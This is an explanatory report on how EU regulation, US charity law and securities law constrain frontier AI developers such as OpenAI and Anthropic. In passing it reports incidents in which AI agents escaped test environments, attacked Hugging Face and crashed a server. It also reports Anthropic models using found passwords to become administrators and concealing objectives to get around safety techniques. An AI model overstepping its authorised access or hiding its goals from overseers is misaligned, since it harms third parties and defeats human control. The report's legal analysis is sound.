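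Whether a company may ignore a request for information also depends on whether the request concerns a model or a system. The AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into the largest online platforms. For these systems, Article 75a lets a company ignore a simple request but not one made by formal decision.

| Request | No answer | Misleading answer |
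|---|---|---|
| To a model provider under Article 91 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| About an AI system, by simple request | No penalty | Fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| About an AI system, by decision | The company must answer, and the Office can seek a fine for an incomplete reply | Fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

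In August the Office sent model providers letters titled "Simple request for information", which left it unclear whether they had to reply, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyer who knows EU competition law, where companies may ignore simple requests, could take the title to mean that a reply was optional. Article 91 has no separate category of simple requests and says that the provider "shall supply" the information, so the better reading is that a provider can be fined for not replying. But a fine requires intent or negligence, and a company that had relied on the title would have a respectable excuse. The Commission could settle this by saying in its next letter that the provider has to reply.

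A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer through negligence. If it sent the Office a wrong test result because nobody had checked the logs, it could be liable even if everyone involved believed the figure.

### What a fine could cost

Consider an invented provider with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion. Three per cent of that is:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum fine for this company is €1.2 billion, because that is far more than the fixed amount of €15 million, which matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. It is also more than a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. Suppose, as in the California example, that complying would delay a release by two weeks and cost the company 5% of its revenue for that time, or about €77 million. If the chance of paying the maximum fine were slightly more than 6%, the expected fine would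 exceed the saving from not complying.

The Commission may well fine companies much less than the maximum, because it has to consider the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the penalty proportionate. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, so the fine was less than 0.3% of turnover. At that rate the invented provider would pay no more than about €120 million, and the chance of a fine would have to be about 64% before the expected fine exceeded the saving.

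Before imposing even a modest fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information about that conduct restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

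US political pressure may also restrain the Commission. Soares reports that President Trump reacted to the Google fine by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatening it with "a very big price".

### The August requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in Europe, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Borak (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman about the requests on 26 August, so Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, must be wrong to date them to 29 August. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote on the weekend of 29–30 August.

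Accounts also differ on how many companies received each kind of request. The Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests on two subjects, safety and copyright, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq places all of these companies in the copyright group. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Her figures roughly add up to the Commission's total, so Mondaq probably mistook that total for the number of companies asked about copyright.

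The safety questions went beyond what California requires developers to publish. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, lists questions about how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and how they secure their buildings and hardware. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations is especially useful because a developer can truthfully announce that outsiders tested its model even if it ignored everything they advised.

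Virkkunen said the Commission had sent companies the questions together with guidance on how to conduct an outside evaluation. The Commission has also been consulting experts on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be.

At first the Commission named no recipients. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had replied by publication. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She had said earlier that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

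The Commission has since increased the pressure, at least in public. In September a spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine models itself (reported in etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). In October Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes an investigation of the two companies, but the subjects it lists match the August requests, and a request comes before any formal proceedings. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction under the new powers and had not published the companies' answers.

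### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The Hugging Face attack came out of a test involving an unreleased model, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

This position is slightly strange, because it would make the law's coverage of a test depend on whether the test fails. The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company could reply that the duty binds only providers, and that a model that has never reached the market has no provider. If the courts agreed, the Office would have little authority over an unreleased model that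 a developer uses internally, even though such a model can evidently attack other companies. Whatever the courts decide, the Office can ask OpenAI how it secures its other models that are on the European market.

### Who learns of an incident first

Critics thought the EU was slow to react to the July attack. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. It says he also urged the Office to use its powers more actively.

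The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them privately about their models' attacks before the news became public. That answers part of Benifei's charge, because the Commission already knew even if Parliament found out from a blog. But the officials did not say how long before publication they were told, and an hour's warning would have been of little use. Early notification also depends on the developer noticing the attack, which OpenAI was slow to do in July.

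If the Office relied only on developers' reports, it would therefore learn of some incidents late and perhaps never learn of others. But businesses that build on a model can also file complaints about its provider, and employees can use a confidential whistleblower tool. Members of the public can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, but the dedicated channel for complaints about models is for those businesses. A campaign group such as the Midas Project would probably do best to complain about a product, such as a chatbot, rather than the model behind it.

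The Office has few people to review the information it receives. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, thinks the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems right given the staffing, and sending the safety questions to about 10 companies is consistent with it.

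### Reports that the public cannot read

Companies send their documents to the Office through a confidential platform, and the Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public therefore can't compare what a developer tells the regulator with what it says publicly. The public also has trouble judging the regulator, because outsiders might never find out if the Office received an alarming report and did nothing.

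California requires the largest developers to publish frameworks and model reports, which Europeans can also read. The fuller versions of these documents, the incident reports, and the answers to the August requests remain private.

Some of this secrecy has good reasons behind it. A company can warn a regulator about a security flaw before it is fixed, while a public warning at that stage would help attackers. That reason no longer applies once the flaw is fixed, so it justifies delaying publication more than withholding the information permanently.

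Trade secrets and dangerous technical details need to stay confidential for longer, but they rarely make up a whole report. Under the Commission's July rules, in proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted version and describe what it has removed. The rules are mainly meant to let an accused company see the evidence against it, but the Commission could ask for the same kind of redacted version of a model report and publish it.

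The argument that privacy makes companies franker is harder to assess. An engineer may write more openly about a failed test if journalists will never read the report. But the Office can still fine the company for what a confidential report reveals. Fear of penalties may be why OpenAI was apparently more open with METR than with California's Attorney General. If that fear keeps companies quiet, the Office would get franker reports by promising lower fines for prompt disclosure, and it could still publish more of what it receives.

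## OpenAI's charitable duties: attorneys general, donors and the Musk lawsuit

OpenAI answers to the AI Office and also to the attorneys general of two American states, because it began as a charity and a charity still controls it. An organisation that accepts money for a charitable purpose must keep to that purpose, and certain outsiders can go to court if it does not. The duty covers what the organisation does with its money and power, so a developer can breach it without making a false statement.

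### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

A charitable duty can come from a nonprofit's founding documents, which set the purposes it must pursue, or from the terms of a gift. In California, a donor creates a charitable trust by giving property for a charitable purpose and intending to bind the recipient to that purpose. The purpose can be broad, such as medical research at a hospital, but a gift for an organisation's general use does not create a trust.

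A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to enforce its duties themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", whom the state attorney general represents. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the narrow circumstances in which others can sue. Until 1964 only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, partly because leaving all enforcement to one office was impractical. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over a professorship in heart and chest surgery that the university had not filled with anyone qualified. The general public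 still cannot sue, because the courts want to protect charities from harassment.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They agreed that its technology should benefit the public, that they would try to make it open source, and that nobody should profit from it privately. They also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity.

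By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns, and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in January 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

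Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024 and coordinated it with California's Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions", but by then pressure from both states had led the company to agree to leave the nonprofit in control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests.

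The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, they wrote that OpenAI and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*. They wrote after a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide that ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged. Both states dropped their objections in late October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and a stake of about a quarter, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

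### The safety terms of October 2025

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms on safety and oversight. Delaware announced similar ones.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests |
| Safety and Security Committee | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, reviews how the company develops and releases models, and has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions |
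| Power to stop a release | The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds |
| Committee chair | The chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend its meetings and receives all the safety information it gets |
| Reports and meetings | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter |
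| Notice | The nonprofit tells Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority, and gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or of the company's mission |

Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice. But the notice rights concern changes to the corporation, and no term expressly requires OpenAI to tell either state when a model escapes a test or a safeguard fails. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations" for its meetings with Bonta's office. That may well include such incidents, but the wording leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

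The rule that directors may consider only the mission is the most ambitious term, and it would be difficult to enforce. A mission to benefit humanity does not settle whether a particular model is safe enough to release. The rule mostly limits the reasons directors may act on. For example, they may not approve a risky release because shareholders want the revenue. To prove a breach, a state would need evidence of why the directors made their decision.

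### What the states can do about a breach

The California agreement sets no fine. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. State law also lets him sue to stop or correct a breach of charitable trust, or to recover damages for it.

Bonta also made his decision not to object conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. If he learned that OpenAI had misled him in 2025, he could argue that he was free to oppose the restructuring. A judge would probably be reluctant to undo it now that outside investors hold shares in the new company, but the condition gives OpenAI a reason to be truthful with him.

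As far as is publicly known, neither state has invoked the agreements since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's November lawsuit relies on other laws. The states may have raised the terms in the meetings, which are confidential.

The fullest public check of OpenAI's compliance is a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring. Two of the report's five signatories work for Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. The report rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission rule because of events before the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by agents to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests.

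These facts suggest bad judgement, but they don't show a breach of the mission rule. The rule binds directors and members of the safety committee, and nothing public shows that any of them took these decisions or put money first. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If nobody did, the committee could not use its powers when they mattered most.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to wait, and had delayed other releases by requesting more data. His testimony partly answers a critic named Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The public does not know which releases the committee delayed, or why.

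Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had staff to help the committee, whose members all work part-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit can stop a release. In September every director except Kolter still sat on both boards, although OpenAI had agreed to have a second director serve only the nonprofit by late October.

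### Musk's case as a donor

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued in August 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a closed, profit-seeking business with Microsoft's help.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no right to sue because much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, in which a sponsoring organisation owns the money and the donor only recommends where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026 that a donor who sets the terms of a charitable trust can sue to enforce them, even if the money went through an intermediary. Her ruling helps large donors who attach conditions to their gifts, though it does not bind other judges.

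It was less clear whether Musk had attached any conditions to his gifts. In March 2025 the judge called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI said the gifts were unconditional. Musk claimed two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Neither was a promise about safety. Open-source release can even make a powerful model harder to control, since anyone who has a copy can try to remove its safeguards.

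Musk also had evidence about what OpenAI's leaders privately intended. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman assured him they wanted to continue with it. That November Brockman wrote in his private files that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose.) In January 2018 Brockman still told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. The judge held that a jury could find an intention to deceive, though Brockman's note could also be read as an attempt to avoid lying.

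No jury considered that question, because Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) quotes his explanation that he wanted to "streamline the case" around the charitable mission. That left two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense). Musk had sought up to $134 billion, but Swift (2026), in *Musk 'irrevocably' commits not to pocket OpenAI, Microsoft disgorgement billions*, reported that he promised the judge he would take none of it for himself, xAI or any fund he controlled.

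### Dismissed as too late

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and filed on 5 August 2024, so that claim failed if he knew, or should have known, of the conduct before 5 August 2021. The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

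Musk testified that he learned OpenAI was operating as a for-profit company only in 2022, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). The record contained a lot of evidence that he knew earlier. Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". His best reply was that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him little about how much it had moved out of the nonprofit. Altman's 2019 message, for example, assured him that investors "should never expect a profit".

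The court did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims were filed too late, so they never considered whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. OpenAI's lawyer, Bill Savitt, overstated the verdict when he told the Daily Journal that the jury had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk was equally wrong to say there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. Even a full verdict would have addressed nonprofit status and open source, but not whether OpenAI had developed AI safely.

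Musk promised to appeal. 高 explains that Musk first asked the judge for a separate final judgment, because antitrust and other claims in the case are still undecided. By mid-August she had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal, while a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a different appeal, in xAI's trade secrets lawsuit.

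California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most charitable-trust cases, so Bonta could raise some of the same questions even if a donor waited too long to sue. But he negotiated the restructuring himself, so he has little reason to do so unless new facts emerge.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

The lawsuit also let OpenAI demand documents from groups outside the case. In 2025 the company subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. Both had criticised the restructuring while the states were still reviewing it.

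The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that a sheriff served OpenAI's subpoena on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, at home. OpenAI sought his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI wanted all his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups. Calvin accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston suspected it wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before the states decided.

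OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied this. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest and ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. Calvin replied that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, but letters to legislators about a transparency bill seem much less likely to help a court decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust. This does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone, but a small group has to spend time and money answering a broad subpoena whatever the motive. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against tactics that would make the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

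### Charity law as a check on developers

Charity law gives outsiders a say in who controls a developer and for what purpose. Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, whereas OpenAI needs Bonta's written consent to end the California agreement. SB 53 mostly holds a developer to standards it has chosen, but the OpenAI terms let a committee stop a release even if it meets them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but still a substantial improvement on the original plan.

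This check applies to few companies. Google, Meta and xAI are ordinary businesses, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation but is not controlled by a charity. Future founders may also learn from OpenAI's experience and avoid charitable status.

Another weakness is that Jennings and Bonta negotiated in private. They bargained for months on behalf of the public, which could not see what they gave up or challenge the result in court. The contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval went to Bonta but has not been published. California also had its own economic interest in the deal. The first term in its agreement commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state, and the preamble praises the jobs and tax revenue the company brings. An official who negotiates over jobs and safety together has a reason to compromise on safety, though we can't tell whether this softened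 the safety terms.

The nonprofit's control could also end, because it depends on the Foundation holding a special class of shares that its board may decide to give up. If a stock-market listing or a new investor led the directors to consider giving them up, Bonta would have 21 days' notice in which to decide whether to go to court.

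## Anthropic's share offering and what investors are told about safety

Anthropic has had public shareholders since November 2026. American securities law lets people who buy shares recover money if the company misled them about something important to the investment, which can include safety. A false statement about testing could cost a developer billions of dollars if it appears in the document used to sell shares, while the same statement in a blog post might only embarrass the company.

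Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The SEC declared it effective on 18 November, and Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each that day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on 20 November, when Anthropic announced that it and some existing holders had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors.

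The SEC does not vouch for these disclosures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The main pressure on Anthropic to be accurate comes from the consequences it would face for inaccuracies.

### What Anthropic told buyers

The risk factors section, which describes what could go wrong, fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX's risk factors filled 38 pages for its June offering. Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

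Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Nolan (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills quotes Anthropic's warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

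According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. People may circumvent its filters and monitoring, or staff may switch them off by accident.

Most of this concerns possible future events, but Anthropic also reported past incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

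### False statements in the filing

An investor who sues over a registration statement under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 has to show that, when it took effect, it contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact. An omission counts if the law required the company to disclose the fact or if the document was misleading without it. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the total mix of information available.

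The investor does not have to show that Anthropic knew of the error or was careless, and usually need not have read the filing. The company's only real defences are that the statement was true or immaterial, that the investor already knew the truth, that something else caused the loss, or that the suit came too late. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the filing. The company has no good-faith exemption like the one in SB 53.

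City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* relays a *Financial Times* report that the UK AI Security Institute did not get early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic had written, "The UK AI Security Institute tests our models before release," the sentence would be true of some models, but an investor could argue that omitting the exception made it misleading. The dispute would then be about whether the omission was material, since many shareholders may not care who tested which model.

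### Later statements

Anthropic will keep making safety claims in annual reports, model reports and interviews. Investors can challenge those claims under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, which is harder to use than Section 11. The investor has to prove a material misstatement, scienter (a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness), reliance on the misstatement, and a loss it caused. Courts usually presume reliance when shares trade in an efficient market, because the price should reflect what the company has told the public.

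In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company does not violate this rule's ban on misleading statements by leaving something out, unless the omission makes something it did say misleading. A developer that never mentions its biological-weapons tests may therefore face less legal risk under this ban than one that describes only the favourable results.

Rule 10b-5 already covered what Anthropic told its private investors. Since the listing, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares and become a plaintiff, and a sentence in a model report can move the price of publicly traded shares.

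### Praise and warnings

Courts dismiss many legal claims over vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on it. "We are deeply committed to safety" is a standard example. A specific statement, such as "We tested this model for four weeks", would not be puffery. Anthropic's phrase "strongest safeguards", which City AM quotes in its headline, probably would be, unless the company said which safeguards it was comparing and how it had measured them.

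Warnings help a company because an investor who was told that safeguards might fail can't easily claim that the company promised they would work. In 1995, Congress gave extra legal protection to forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. That protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts have developed a similar doctrine that can apply to offering documents.

But a company can't safely warn investors that something *could* happen when it already has. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. After that case, an AI developer whose models had broken into other companies'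 computers would take a considerable legal risk if it warned only that they might do so. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to insist that it disclose the four incidents, though it may have had other reasons too.

### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Many safety claims are opinions, and the leading case on opinions in registration statements is *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors when it sold shares that it believed its contracts with drug makers complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued under Section 11.

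The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. Consider an invented sentence in a developer's registration statement: "We believe our safeguards are adequate." If terrorists defeat the safeguards a year later, the sentence does not become false. Investors would need one of the following:

- *The company did not believe it.* An email in which the chief executive called the safeguards hopeless the week before the filing would be strong evidence. State of mind matters here even though Section 11 does not normally require scienter.
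- *The sentence contained a false fact.* If the company had written "adequate, because outside testers could not break them", and the testers had broken them in an afternoon, the stated reason would be untrue whatever the executives believed.
- *The company left out something important about the basis for its opinion.* A reader of "we believe our safeguards are adequate" will assume that somebody tested them. The sentence could mislead if nobody had, or if the safety team had formally concluded the opposite.

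The Court limited the last of these. Investors do not expect every fact behind an opinion to support it, so a company need not disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed with the rest. By the same reasoning, it would not have to disclose one engineer's doubts about a safeguard. Doubts held by the head of the safety team are a harder case, and the answer would depend on what they were. City AM reports that Anthropic's alignment science lead put the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% but judged the risk from current models to be low. That view does not contradict an opinion that the safeguards on current models are adequate.

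Courts also read an opinion together with the hedges around it. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will work, so an investor would find it difficult to claim to have taken their success as certain. But that statement would not excuse the company for hiding a test that the safeguards had already failed. Courts apply similar standards to promises, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in February.

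### If a safety failure hits the share price

Suppose a registration statement like Anthropic's had said, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release," but the company had skipped the test for one model. In June 2027 criminals use that model in an attack that injures hundreds of people, and a journalist discovers the missing test. The shares fall from $100 to $60 and stay there. This scenario is invented, but the table uses the real offering price and the first-day prices in Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

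| Investor | Loss per share | Most under Section 11 | Most under Rule 10b-5, if the company knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering at $83, still holds | $23 | $23 | $23 |
| Bought when trading opened at $111.50, still holds | $51.50 | $23 | $40 |
| Bought in the offering, sold at the first day's close of $97.17 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bought in May 2027 at $100, still holds | $40 | $23, if the share came from the offering | $40 |

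Section 11 counts losses only from the offering price of $83 down, so the investor who paid $111.50 cannot recover the amount paid above that. Under Rule 10b-5, the same investor can claim up to $40 for the fall that followed the news, but nothing for the earlier slide from $111.50 to $100, which was unrelated to the missing test. The buyer in May may also find it hard to sue under Section 11, because the Supreme Court confirmed in a 2023 case about Slack that it protects only people who can trace their shares to the registration statement. By May, insiders may have sold older, unregistered shares into the same market, and these are hard to distinguish from the registered ones.

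If the owners of all the shares in the offering recovered the full amount, the company would owe:

1.127 billion × $23 = $25.9 billion

If the company proved that $10 of the loss on each share came from a general fall in technology shares, damages would drop to $14.7 billion. Most securities suits that survive a motion to dismiss settle, usually for a small fraction of the theoretical damages. Even 5% of $25.9 billion is about $1.3 billion, or 1,300 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Even a developer that could ignore California's fine would have to take this liability seriously. However, the company's shareholders ultimately bear the cost, including many of the people the suit is meant to compensate.

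Neither claim would compensate the hundreds of people injured in the attack for their injuries, because both cover only investors' losses on the shares. An injured person would have to bring a different claim, such as negligence, and prove that the company's carelessness caused the injury. Securities damages also have little to do with how much harm the attack caused. If the price had fallen only to $90, investors who bought at $83 would have no Section 11 damages, however many people the attack had hurt.

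The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, criticizes securities law for assuming that the worst outcome is financial. That assumption is hard to apply to a company that warns of human extinction. thezvi notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone.

### What the SEC has punished

The SEC can act without waiting for an investor to sue. Its early cases over false claims about AI, known as AI washing, were mostly small, and they involved companies that exaggerated how much AI they used.

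| Company | What the SEC alleged | Outcome or sum |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions (March 2024) | Two investment advisers misdescribed their use of AI | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Joonko (June 2024) | The founder of a recruitment company lied about its customers and technology | Fraud charges over at least $21 million raised |
| Rimar Capital (October 2024) | The firm and its executives misrepresented an AI trading platform | Penalties of $310,000 |
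| Presto Automation (January 2025) | A listed company overstated how far its AI could take restaurant orders without people | An order to stop, with no fine |
| Nate (April 2025) | The founder of a shopping app claimed AI completed purchases that workers made by hand | Fraud charges over more than $42 million raised |

None of these cases concerned whether a model was dangerous. The closest precedent comes from aviation. In 2022 the SEC charged Boeing and its former chief executive with misleading investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle the charges, and the former chief executive $1 million. Boeing had told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any ever flown, though it knew a flight-control system needed fixing. The SEC planned to use the money to compensate investors, so the victims' families had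 to seek compensation elsewhere.

Boeing's case suggests that the SEC could pursue a developer for a false safety claim after a disaster. Such a case would probably be harder if no disaster had happened, because investors might not have lost anything and the developer could argue that the claim was immaterial.

### Who controls Anthropic

Investors who dislike a company's conduct can normally try to replace its directors. Anthropic's shareholders have little chance of doing so, because the company separated voting power from ownership. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes these classes of share:

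| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

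The single Class F share has no economic value, but it lets the founders outvote everyone else on general matters. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each own only 1.3% of the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold much larger stakes in non-voting shares.

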